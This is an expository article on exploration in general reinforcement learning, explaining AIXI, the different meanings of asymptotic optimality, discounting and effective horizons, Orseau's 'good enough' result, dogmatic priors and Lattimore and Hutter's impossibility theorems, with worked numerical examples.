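# Exploration methods that make reinforcement learners optimal in the limit in all computable environments

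## What does it mean for a learner to be optimal in the limit?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. Since the agent does not initially know how the environment works, it has to divide its time between exploration (trying things in order to learn) and exploitation (collecting the rewards it already knows how to get). It may never discover a better course of action if it explores too little, but an agent that explores too much gives up reward to gather information it no longer needs.

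General reinforcement learning is the theoretical study of this problem under very weak assumptions about the environment. Its best-known model is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Roughly, AIXI weights all computable environments by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too early and then act suboptimally for ever. Other researchers have since designed agents that explore enough to become optimal in the limit in every environment of a very large class. However, "optimal in the limit" has several precise meanings, and an agent can satisfy one but not another.

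### Agents, histories and environments

The interaction runs in steps t = 1, 2, 3, .... At each step the agent chooses an action from a finite set and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the complete list of actions and percepts so far. A policy maps every possible history to a probability distribution over actions. An environment maps a history and a next action to a probability distribution over percepts. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 loses little generality, because one can shift and rescale bounded rewards without changing which policies are best, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

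A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action after every history, and a deterministic environment does the same with percepts. A stochastic policy can choose its actions at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. The probability goes to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent still explores infinitely often.

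Most of the literature studies a much narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the observation is called the "state". Learning guarantees for MDPs usually require the agent to visit every state many times. Often they also assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time whatever policy it follows. Exploration is fairly easy under these conditions. Cohen and colleagues remark that well-known simple rules, such as occasionally taking a random action, achieve optimality in the limit in MDPs.

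General environments may never return to an earlier state. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot deep in a conversation, which will never see that conversation in the same state again. The agent may also be unable to observe some information, some of its actions may be irreversible, and the environment may change its behaviour after a million steps. The agent cannot assume that any part of its past is irrelevant, so policies and environments take whole histories as input.

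One remaining simplification is that the agent stands outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it suits a program that plays chess or Go, but fits less well where the world contains and runs the agent's computer.

### Why all computable environments?

Theorems in this field assume that the true environment, μ, belongs to a countable class M of candidate environments. A larger class makes this assumption weaker.

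Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give a philosophical reason to choose the computable environments. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that one can intuitively compute. A stronger version says that the universe itself is computable, possibly with the help of a source of random noise. For anyone who accepts both, the computable stochastic environments are the largest class of interest. Leike adds that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and finite average energy can hold only a finite amount of information and pass through finitely many states per unit of time. These arguments don't prove the thesis, which Lattimore and Hutter call unprovable. A more modest defence, which does not depend on physics, is that the class contains every MDP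 with finitely many states and computable probabilities, including those in which the agent sees only part of the state. These include most problems that AI researchers have formalised.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) defines a stochastic environment as computable if programs can compute lower and upper bounds on each of its probabilities that are at most 1/n apart, for any n. Programs are finite strings, so there are only countably many computable environments, and a learner can give each of them a positive prior probability.

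The class is so large that, for every number k, it contains an environment that looks dull up to step k and only then opens a path to high rewards. No finite amount of experience rules out all of these environments at once. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, concludes that one cannot fix a step at which to evaluate the agent, because the time it needs depends on the environment. Theorists therefore ask whether the agent's performance approaches the best possible as t goes to infinity.

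### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

An infinite stream of rewards may have an infinite sum, so the theory attaches a weight γ(t) ≥ 0 to the reward at step t and requires that all the weights together have a finite sum. Let Γ(t) = γ(t) + γ(t+1) + γ(t+2) + … be the weight that remains from step t onwards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is the expected discounted future reward divided by this remaining weight:

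V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γ(t)) × expected value of [γ(t)r(t) + γ(t+1)r(t+1) + …], given h.

The optimal value V∗(ν, h) is the highest value that any policy achieves in ν from the history h. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do values.

Without the division by Γ(t), the limit results would be trivial. If γ(t) = 0.99^t, for example, the weight remaining after 1,000 steps is about 0.004 per cent of what it was at the start. The undivided value of every policy therefore goes to zero, so every agent's value would approach the optimal value, however badly the agent acted. With the division, an environment that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step has the value 1/2 throughout.

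The effective horizon measures how many future steps matter to such a value. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the smallest number of steps k for which Γ(t+k)/Γ(t) is less than ε, and writes it H(t, ε). Rewards after those k steps can change the value only by less than ε. (Lattimore and Hutter instead use the fraction p of the weight that the horizon covers, so their p corresponds to 1 − ε.) The table compares horizons for three discount functions. Its last three columns give approximate horizons for ε = 0.1, with a geometric discount factor of 0.99.

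| Weight γ(t) | Remaining weight Γ(t) | Growth of the horizon | At t = 100 | At t = 10,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t (geometric) | 100 × 0.99^t | constant | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| exp(−√t)/√t | about 2 exp(−√t) | like √t | 51 | 466 | 4,610 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | linear in t | 900 | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |

Geometric discounting is the simplest case. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ratio Γ(t+k)/Γ(t) equals 0.99^k, which does not depend on the step t, so the agent looks equally far ahead at every step.

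In the second case the ratio is about exp(√t − √(t+k)). It falls below ε once √(t+k) exceeds √t + ln(1/ε), and squaring both sides gives a horizon of about 2√t ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))². Leike and colleagues omit the factor 2 from their formula, but this does not change the rate of growth.

For the third, 1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1), so all terms but the first cancel in the sum that defines Γ(t), which leaves 1/t. The ratio is then t/(t+k), and the horizon is about t(1/ε − 1) steps. With ε = 0.1, this agent always looks ahead about nine times as many steps as it has already taken.

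A discount function has a bounded horizon if, for each ε, the horizon never exceeds some fixed number of steps. Geometric discounting has this property, and the agent of Cohen and colleagues depends on it. Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons for considering non-geometric discounting. First, people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older, and an artificial agent might reasonably do the same. Second, whether an agent that is optimal in the limit exists can depend on how fast the horizon grows.

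### Prior, posterior and mixture

Most agents in this literature are Bayesian. They start with a prior w that gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. For AIXI, the weight is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The theorems about optimality in the limit don't require this particular prior. Cohen and colleagues, for example, assume a prior with finite entropy that gives positive weight to every environment in the class, and they assume that the class contains the true environment.

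The Bayesian mixture ξ is the average of all the environments, each with its prior weight. It functions as one big environment, and its predictions are the agent's predictions. As a history h accumulates, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h)/ξ(h),

where ν(h) is the probability of the percepts in h according to ν, given the actions in h. Suppose that the class has only two members and that the agent's actions make no difference in either. Environment A pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise pays nothing, while B does so with probability 0.5. From equal prior weights, the mixture gives a first reward the probability 0.65. If the reward comes, the posterior weight of A rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or about 0.62, and the mixture now expects the next reward with probability 0.68. B loses weight but stays in play, because in a stochastic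 environment a single percept may just be luck. A deterministic environment that had predicted no reward would drop to weight zero immediately.

A policy's value in the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the individual environments. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises this average, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for roughly the class of all computable environments.

Such an agent can learn from everything it sees and still not act optimally. Leike proves that, for the policy the agent follows, the value according to the mixture converges to the true value with probability 1. The agent therefore learns the value of its own behaviour, but the result does not cover policies it never tries, and one of those may be much better. Predictions that match its experience do not show that the agent is optimal, so a separate standard has to compare it with the best policy for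 the true environment.

### Three guarantees

Write gap(t) for the difference V∗(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h), where h is the history that the agent itself has produced before step t. The gap lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much value the agent is about to lose by following its own policy π instead of the best one for μ. It varies from run to run, because the agent and the environment may both act at random. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strong and a weak guarantee in 2011, for deterministic environments, and Leike and colleagues work with a third, which lies between the two in spirit though not in logic:

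- Strong asymptotic optimality: in every environment of the class, the gap goes to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: in every environment of the class, the expected gap goes to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: in every environment of the class, the average of gap(1), …, gap(t) goes to zero with probability 1.

The strong guarantee applies to each run as a whole. In almost every run, the gap stays below 0.01 from some step on, and below 0.001 from some later step on. The guarantee sets no limit on how late these steps come, and they may differ between runs and environments.

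Optimality in mean concerns many runs at one moment. If a thousand independent copies of the agent faced the same environment, then at any sufficiently late step only a few would have a large gap, though not always the same few. Because the gap is always between 0 and 1, optimality in mean is equivalent to the probability of a gap larger than ε going to zero for every ε > 0. Leike and colleagues compare it to the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, but without a rate of convergence. They think concrete rates are probably impossible to obtain for classes this large.

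The weak guarantee concerns the average gap over time in a single run. It allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the share of steps they take up shrinks to zero. For instance, if the average gap over the first n steps is 0.01, the gap exceeds 0.1 on at most a tenth of those steps. Lattimore and Hutter concede that this definition is somewhat arbitrary, since one could tighten it to allow far fewer serious errors. They chose the loosest version that still made sense to them, and even that proved unattainable for some discount functions.

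All three guarantees concern the agent's value, which is an expectation over its future actions, including its future coin tosses. A small chance of exploring at the next step therefore adds only a little to the gap, even if the exploratory action would lose a lot of reward. This is how an agent can keep exploring forever while its gap goes to zero. But if one toss commits the agent to a long detour with low reward, then once the toss comes up "explore", most of the lost reward counts toward the gap without being scaled down by the small chance of exploring.

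The strong guarantee implies the other two. If a sequence of numbers converges to zero, then so do its running averages, which gives the weak guarantee. If random quantities between 0 and 1 converge to zero with probability 1, then their expected values do too, by the bounded convergence theorem, which gives optimality in mean.

The weak guarantee does not imply the guarantee in mean, nor the reverse, and two sequences of gaps show this. In the first, the gap is 1 at every power of two (steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and 0 at all other steps. The first 1,000 steps contain ten errors and the first million contain twenty, so the running average goes to zero. The gap itself does not, because it keeps returning to 1. Nothing in the sequence is random, so the expected gap equals the gap and does not go to zero either. This sequence therefore meets the weak guarantee and fails the other two.

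An actual policy can produce a slight variation on this pattern. Leike and colleagues consider a slot machine with two arms, one of which always pays 1 and the other always 0, and a player who pulls the bad arm exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Under geometric discounting with factor γ, the gap at each of those steps is at least 1 − γ, so with γ = 1/2 it keeps returning to at least 1/2 forever. The gap is also positive just before a bad pull, because the value already counts the coming loss. But each bad pull adds less than 1 in total to the gaps at and before its step, and the average gap over time still tends to zero.

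For the opposite case, we can divide time into blocks, where block k runs from step 2^k to step 2^(k+1) − 1. In each block from k = 1 on, the gap is 1 throughout with probability 1/k and 0 throughout otherwise, independently of the other blocks. The expected gap at any step in block k is 1/k, which is 1/9 at step 1,000 and 1/19 at step one million. It goes to zero slowly, but it does go to zero, so the sequence converges in mean.

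Its running average does not converge to zero. The probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have an infinite sum and the blocks are independent, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma infinitely many blocks go wrong with probability 1. Each block is slightly longer than all the earlier steps combined, so whenever a block goes wrong, more than half of the steps up to its end have been errors, and the average is back above 1/2. This happens infinitely often, although bad blocks become rare (between three and four are expected in the first million steps).

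The distinction has caused some confusion in the literature. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent based on Thompson sampling (acting on environments drawn at random from the posterior) as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is optimal in mean, but expressly left open whether it is also weakly asymptotically optimal.

Theorists also use relaxed versions of these guarantees, in which the gap only has to end up within a fixed tolerance ε. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a strong guarantee of this relaxed kind for an agent that predicts its own returns directly instead of modelling the environment. The guarantee holds if the agent's prior gives positive weight to the truth, which is called a "grain of truth" condition.

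### The comparison starts from the agent's own history

Both values in the definition of the gap start from the agent's own history h. The agent is therefore compared with the best continuation of that history, rather than with a policy that acted well from the beginning.

Leike uses a pair of environments from Hutter to show how much a learner can lose on a single choice. In one environment, action α at the first step leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever, and action β leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever. The other environment has the two actions swapped. An agent that starts with α in the first environment gets reward 0 from then on, as would any other policy in its place. From step 2, the optimal value and the agent's value are both 0, so there is no gap between them. If the class contains only these two environments, every policy satisfies even the strong guarantee.

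The agent does badly, however, when judged by regret. Regret is the undiscounted expected reward an agent loses compared with following the best informed policy from the start, and after 1,000 steps this agent has lost 1,000 units. No first move is safe in both environments, so every policy has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

A guarantee about the limit protects an agent against giving up on learning, but not against making a fatal mistake while learning. Lattimore and Hutter saw this weakness when they introduced the definitions, and thought it seemed unavoidable when learning in environments without ergodicity. *AIXIjs* concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments, which is fair up to a point.

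Asymptotic optimality remains the standard mainly because the alternatives are worse. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Bayes-optimality depends on the prior, and with a badly chosen prior a Bayes-optimal agent can behave almost arbitrarily badly. Regret that grows more slowly than time would be a meaningful achievement, but the heaven-and-hell pair rules it out unless one assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only notion left for the general problem that is neither trivial nor dependent on the prior.

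## Why does AIXI stop exploring?

AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in the Bayesian mixture ξ and has no separate mechanism for exploration. It therefore tries an unfamiliar action only if the expected reward from what it would learn exceeds the expected reward it would give up. Otherwise it keeps taking familiar actions and may never receive the evidence that would change its behavior.

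### How AIXI values information

Let h be the history before step t. The value of taking action a next, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

Q(a, h) = (1/Γ(t)) × expected value, under ξ, of [γ(t)r(t) + Γ(t+1)V∗(ξ, h′)],

where h′ is the history h extended by a and the percept that follows. AIXI takes an action with the highest Q. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that it may break ties in any way, so strictly speaking there are many AIXIs.

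The term V∗(ξ, h′) includes the benefit of learning because AIXI computes it with the posterior it will have after the percept. If the percept might reveal a better course of action, the term includes the extra reward from switching to it. An observation that would not change any later action adds no such benefit. AIXI therefore accounts for all possible future learning when it plans, but weights it by its current beliefs.

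Under geometric discounting with factor g, the formula reduces to (1 − g) times the next reward plus g times the value afterwards.

### An example with two environments

Suppose that the class contains only two deterministic environments, A and B, and that the agent has two actions, "safe" and "try". The rewards are the same at every step:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
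| try | 0 | 1 |

The agent gives B a prior weight of 0.1 and discounts geometrically with factor 0.9. A single "try" would tell it which environment it is in. If it is in B, it can go on trying and receive 1 at every step, which has the value 1. If it is in A, it gets 0 once and then returns to "safe", which has the value 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. From the agent's point of view, trying is therefore worth

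0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.586.

Playing safe forever is worth 0.6, so the agent plays safe. The reward of 0.6 is equally likely in A and B, so the agent's beliefs do not change. It therefore faces the same choice at every step and never tries the other action.

In A this is the best policy. In B the agent gets 0.4 less than the best policy at every step, so the gap stays at 0.4 and the agent fails all three guarantees. Its predictions are still perfect, because it expects a reward of 0.6 each time and gets it.

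For a general prior weight p on B, trying is worth p + (1 − p) × 0.6g. This exceeds 0.6 exactly when

p > 0.6(1 − g)/(1 − 0.6g).

The threshold is 0.130 for g = 0.9 and 0.015 for g = 0.99. A failed attempt lowers value by 0.6(1 − g), while a successful one raises it by 0.4 whatever the discount factor, so a more patient agent will try at a lower probability of success. But the threshold is positive for every g below 1, and an agent that gives B less prior weight than this never learns that it is in B. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) likewise remark in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail in a finite class of deterministic environments even if it gives them all positive prior weight.

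### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

An older theorem seems to contradict this example. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) calls a policy self-optimising if its average value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. It proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising if the class has any self-optimising policy. The class of A and B has one, which is to try once and then repeat whichever action is better.

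AIXI stops exploring because of its horizon. Hutter's original result concerns the average reward over a lifetime of m steps, as m grows. An agent that maximises this average gets a total of 0.6m for playing safe and 0.1m + 0.9 × 0.6(m − 1) for trying at once. Trying at once gives the larger total for every lifetime of 14 steps or more, because the reward lost in one failure is averaged over the agent's whole life. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, one failure lowers the value by 0.06 no matter how long the agent lives.

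Leike states a version of the theorem for discounted values that specifies how the histories are generated. Suppose that some policy π generates the history in the true environment μ, and that there are policies π₁, π₂, … such that, for every environment ν in the class, the gap of πₜ in ν after the first t − 1 steps of this history goes to zero. Then the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ goes to zero on the same history. To conclude that the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, one has to verify the condition on the histories that this agent itself generates. According to Leike, the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's later book was not very explicit on this point.

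The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the posterior-weighted average of the values, so it also minimises the posterior-weighted average of the gaps. Its average gap is therefore no larger than that of πₜ, and because the average gap of πₜ goes to zero, so does that of the Bayes-optimal policy. The gap in μ is at most this average divided by the posterior weight of μ. With probability 1 that weight does not approach zero, so the gap in μ also goes to zero.

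In the example, the agent has played "safe" at every step so far. A policy that plays "safe" for k more steps before it tries has a gap of 0.06 × 0.9^k in A and 0.4 × (1 − 0.9^k) in B. Waiting longer shrinks the gap in A but widens the gap in B, and no choice of k, fixed or random, brings both below 0.052. This holds at every step t, so the condition of the theorem fails.

A growing horizon changes the result. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the next reward has 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, so a failed attempt at step t reduces the value by only 0.6/(t+1). This loss goes to zero, and the policy "try now, then do whatever is better" meets the condition after any history. An agent with prior 0.1 on B makes its attempt at step 25 (step 26 would be just as good). Trying is better than never trying from step 13 on, but until step 25 it is better still to wait a little longer.

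### Orseau's proof

AIXI's environment class is much larger than this. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 for AIXI and every other Bayesian agent with a static prior, meaning one that the agent fixes at the start and updates only by Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents resolve the conflict between exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

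Leike gives a compact version of the proof. It assumes that the class includes all computable environments, that each has positive prior weight, and that the discount function is computable. The proof uses an environment μ with two actions. The exploitation action β always gives a reward of 1/2. The exploration action α sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward and ends where it began. A detour that starts at step t lasts for the effective horizon H(t, 1/t), so all rewards after the detour together contribute less than 1/t to the agent's value. With a geometric discount factor of 0.9, the detour lasts 66 steps at t = 1,000 and 132 steps at t = 1,000,000.

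The best policy in μ is to take β at every step, which has value 1/2. Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent instead starts detours infinitely often. At the start of each detour, the agent's true value is below 1/t. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value, so its estimates at the starts of the detours must also go to zero.

But the estimate cannot fall that far. μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). The agent could always switch to β, which would earn 1/2 in μ, so the agent's value in the mixture is at least w(μ)/2. If w(μ) is 1/1,000, this lower bound is 1/2,000. Once the agent's estimates are accurate to within 1/4,000, a detour after step 4,000 would have an estimated value below the bound. The agent must therefore stop exploring at some step t₀.

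Another environment behaves exactly like μ up to t₀ and from then on gives reward 1 for α. It is computable, because a program for it needs only the program for μ and the number t₀, so it belongs to the class. The agent receives the same percepts there as in μ and takes the same actions. From t₀ on, it collects 1/2 per step when it could get 1, so the gap is 1/2 at every step, which violates even the weak guarantee. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

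A growing horizon does not help in μ. In the example with A and B, it made the reward lost to a one-step test small compared with the rewards still to come. In μ, the detours lengthen with the horizon, and with each one the agent loses nearly all the value it could have had. Leike and Hutter accordingly point out that the self-optimising theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising for that class.

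Some guarantees are impossible for any agent to meet, but Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets the weak guarantee in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. Orseau's proof that AIXI fails needs only deterministic environments, so AIXI fails in a class where another agent succeeds. AIXI may still be rational by its own standards, and Orseau (2013), in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, calls its behaviour "still the most rational one".

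### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's proof does not show how badly AIXI can behave in ordinary tasks, which depends on its prior. The prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language that determines the length of the shortest program for each environment. For pure prediction, this choice matters little. A learner that predicts a computable binary sequence with a simplicity prior makes only finitely many errors, and switching machines changes their number by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For almost any policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI follows it.

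The construction has five steps:

1. Choose any computable policy π, an ordinary mixture ξ over all computable environments, and a small number ε > 0.
2. Define a punishing environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent acts as π would. From the agent's first departure from π onwards, it pays 0 for ever.
3. Form a new mixture ξ′ that gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε). Every environment in the class still has positive weight.
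4. Let the agent follow π. The punishing environment and ξ then assign the same probability to everything that happens, so their relative weights never change.
5. Compare the agent's options after a history h. Continuing with π has the value V(π, ξ, h), in ξ′ as well as in ξ. Any departure earns 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

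AIXI with the mixture ξ′ therefore obeys π after every history for which V(π, ξ, h) > ε. For ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99 per cent of the weight, and AIXI might deviate from π only when it expects π to earn 0.01 or less, because it then has little reward to lose.

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can fail at very simple tasks. On a slot machine with several arms, it can get stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can get stuck in any loop that keeps giving some positive reward. Leike and Hutter also consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the policy π gets exactly every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π does the same, which is worse than random guessing.

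Adding a third environment to the two-environment example produces a much milder version of the effect. Suppose the prior weight of B is 0.3, well above the threshold of 0.130. Trying is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.678, more than the 0.6 from "safe", so the agent tries at once. Now add an environment with prior weight 0.12, in which "safe" pays 0.6 but the first "try" leads to reward 0 for ever. If the other two weights shrink in proportion, trying is worth 0.88 × 0.678 = 0.597, slightly less than "safe". The agent never tries, and since "safe" pays 0.6 in all three environments, it never learns whether it is in the third.

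Patience does much less to offset the risk of a trap than the risk of an ordinary failure, because as g approaches 1, the loss from one wasted step goes to zero but the loss from falling into a trap does not. Even in the limit, a weight of one sixth on the third environment is enough to keep this agent from exploring.

A sensible simplicity prior arguably would not put so much weight on a punishing environment, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind the dogmatic prior should count as unnatural. Yet programs for the ordinary machine need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. There is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would settle whether the dogmatic one qualifies. Markus Müller tried to derive a definition in 2010 from how easily machines can simulate one another, but the stationary distribution his approach required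 turned out not to exist.

### Which failures depend on the prior?

A Bayesian agent explores too little both under the dogmatic prior and in Orseau's proof, but the two failures depend on the prior differently. Leike and Hutter first choose a policy and then construct a prior that enforces it, so a designer can avoid that particular failure by using a different prior. Orseau starts from any positive prior and then finds an environment in which the agent fails. Changing the prior may change t₀, and therefore which environment this is, but such an environment always exists.

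Whether a better prior is enough therefore depends on the environment class and the horizon:

| Environment class | Horizon | Positive priors under which the Bayes-optimal agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | geometric, g = 0.9 | those that give B less than about 0.130 |
| A and B | growing, with weights 1/(t(t+1)) | none |
| Ergodic MDPs with finitely many states | bounded | some, including dogmatic ones |
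| Ergodic MDPs with finitely many states | growing without limit | none |
| All computable environments | any computable discount function | all |

The results for ergodic MDPs follow the same logic as the example. Leike explains that an agent can explore such an environment to any level of confidence in a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts. Once the horizon is long enough, the agent could forget everything, explore from scratch and lose little reward, so the self-optimising theorem applies. If the horizon is bounded, exploration always takes up a fixed share of it, and a pessimistic prior can permanently keep the agent from exploring.

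For the class of all computable environments, no choice of prior is enough, so the agent needs a different rule for choosing actions. It can still use Bayesian inference. Leike observes that a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if another policy explores enough for it. But the agent can't simply explore until the Bayes-optimal policy is close to optimal in the true environment and then switch to it for good, because it would have to know the true environment to tell when to switch.

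## Which limit guarantees are impossible?

AIXI fails because of the way it weighs information against reward, so one might hope that a better rule for choosing actions would meet all three guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that some of them are out of reach for very large groups of policies. Their Theorem 8 concerns the class of all deterministic computable environments and has three parts:

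1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With the discount weights γ(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

In the theorem, a policy is a function from histories to single actions, so all three parts cover only deterministic policies. The theorem also considers only deterministic environments, but this restriction makes it stronger. A guarantee must hold in every environment of a class, so a policy that fails in one deterministic computable environment also has no guarantee for the larger class of all computable stochastic environments.

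The proofs of parts 1 and 3 follow the same plan as Orseau's proof about AIXI. They start with a dull environment μ, show that the policy can explore only a limited amount in it, and then construct a second environment ν that differs from μ only where the policy never explores. Orseau needed the agent's Bayesian estimates to show that exploration ends, but Lattimore and Hutter derive the limit on exploration from the guarantee itself, so their argument covers all deterministic policies.

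### Part 1: strong optimality

The environment μ has two actions. "Up" gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and "down" gives 0. The best policy always goes up and has value 1/2.

Let L(t) be the effective horizon H(t, 3/4), the smallest number of steps from t onwards that carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting, L(t) is 3 for a factor of 0.9 and 29 for a factor of 0.99. Suppose a deterministic policy goes down L(t) times in a row, starting at step t. These steps earn nothing and all later steps earn at most 1/2, so the value at step t is less than 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and the gap is more than 1/8. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so from some step T onwards it never starts such a run.

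The environment ν is identical to μ before step T. From step T on, "up" still gives reward 1/2, and "down" gives 0 until the agent completes a run of L(t) downs that began at some step t ≥ T. The last "down" of that run gives reward 1, and so does every "down" after it. Since the policy never completes such a run, it gets the same percepts in ν as in μ and takes the same actions. Its value in ν is at most 1/2.

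An agent that goes down at every step from t onwards receives reward 0 for L(t) − 1 steps and then reward 1 at every later step. The first L(t) − 1 steps carry at most a quarter of the weight, because L(t) is the smallest number of steps that carry more than a quarter. The agent's value is therefore at least 3/4, and the policy's gap is at least 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 at every step from T on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent receives no reward for two steps and then 1 from the third "down" onwards, so its value is 0.9² = 0.81.

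A program for ν needs only the number T and a way to compute L(t). Some program contains the right T, even if the policy is uncomputable and there is no way to find T. L(t) is computable if the discount function is, and all the well-known discount functions are computable. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some uncomputable discount functions, but expect those functions to be pathological.

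The lock requires a whole run of downs because the value lost to one wasted step goes to zero if the horizon grows. Even a deterministic policy can then keep testing single steps forever. A run of L(t) steps takes up more than a quarter of the weight, however long the horizon becomes. Leike concludes that, in general, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. A shorter test could miss a reward at the end of a long path, and an agent that stops testing would miss a path that opens later.

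The theorem fails in some small classes. In the class of A and B from the section on AIXI, the policy "try once, then repeat whichever action is better" is deterministic and strongly optimal. Environments that change arbitrarily late make strong optimality impossible. Let "safe" give a reward of 0.6 as before, and let Bₖ be an environment in which "try" gives 0 before step k and 1 from step k onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, each "try" in A creates a gap of at least 0.06, so a strongly optimal deterministic policy must eventually stop trying in A. If k is later than its last attempt, the policy plays "safe" forever in Bₖ, with a gap of 0.4 from step k onwards.

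A policy can still meet the weak guarantee in this larger class. It can try at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it receives a reward of 1, and then try at every step. In A, the fraction of steps it spends on failed tries goes to zero, and in Bₖ it detects the change by the next power of two.

### Part 2: computable policies

For any computable deterministic policy π, consider an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because its program can include the program for π. The optimal value is 1 after every history, while π receives 0 at every step. The gap between the optimal value and π's value is therefore always 1, and so is its average over time. The argument works for any discount function.

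Lattimore and Hutter say that this part contains no real new ideas and credit Shane Legg with the method. The method generally fails against an uncomputable policy, because the environment constructed from that policy would also be uncomputable and so outside the class. They also note that the environment is roughly as complex as the policy. They see a practical problem mainly where the world is adversarial or contains other learners.

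The construction seems to depend on knowing the action in advance, which is impossible if the policy is stochastic. Lattimore and Hutter therefore left open whether a computable stochastic policy could be weakly optimal, although they thought it unlikely. Cohen and colleagues state that a simple modification of the 2011 argument shows that no computable policy, even a stochastic one, is strongly optimal, but they do not give the modification.

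One modification that works is to have the environment compute, to within 0.1, the probability that the policy goes up next. If the estimate is at most 1/2, "up" gives a reward of 1 and "down" gives 0. Otherwise the rewards are swapped. After every history, the policy takes the rewarded action with probability at most 0.6, so its value is never above 0.6. The optimal value is 1, so the gap is always at least 0.4.

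This argument goes further than the claim by Cohen and colleagues, because a permanent gap of 0.4 violates the weak guarantee and the guarantee in mean as well as the strong one. It applies to every policy whose action probabilities a program can approximate to any accuracy after every history. An agent that meets any of the three guarantees for all computable environments must therefore be uncomputable, even if its policy is randomised.

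### Part 3: a horizon that grows too fast

Under the weights γ(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), the remaining weight Γ(t) is 1/t, and the t steps from t to 2t − 1 carry half of it. If an agent starts testing an action at step 10,000, the test must last 10,000 steps to cover half of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting with factor 0.99, a test that covers half takes 69 steps, whenever it starts.

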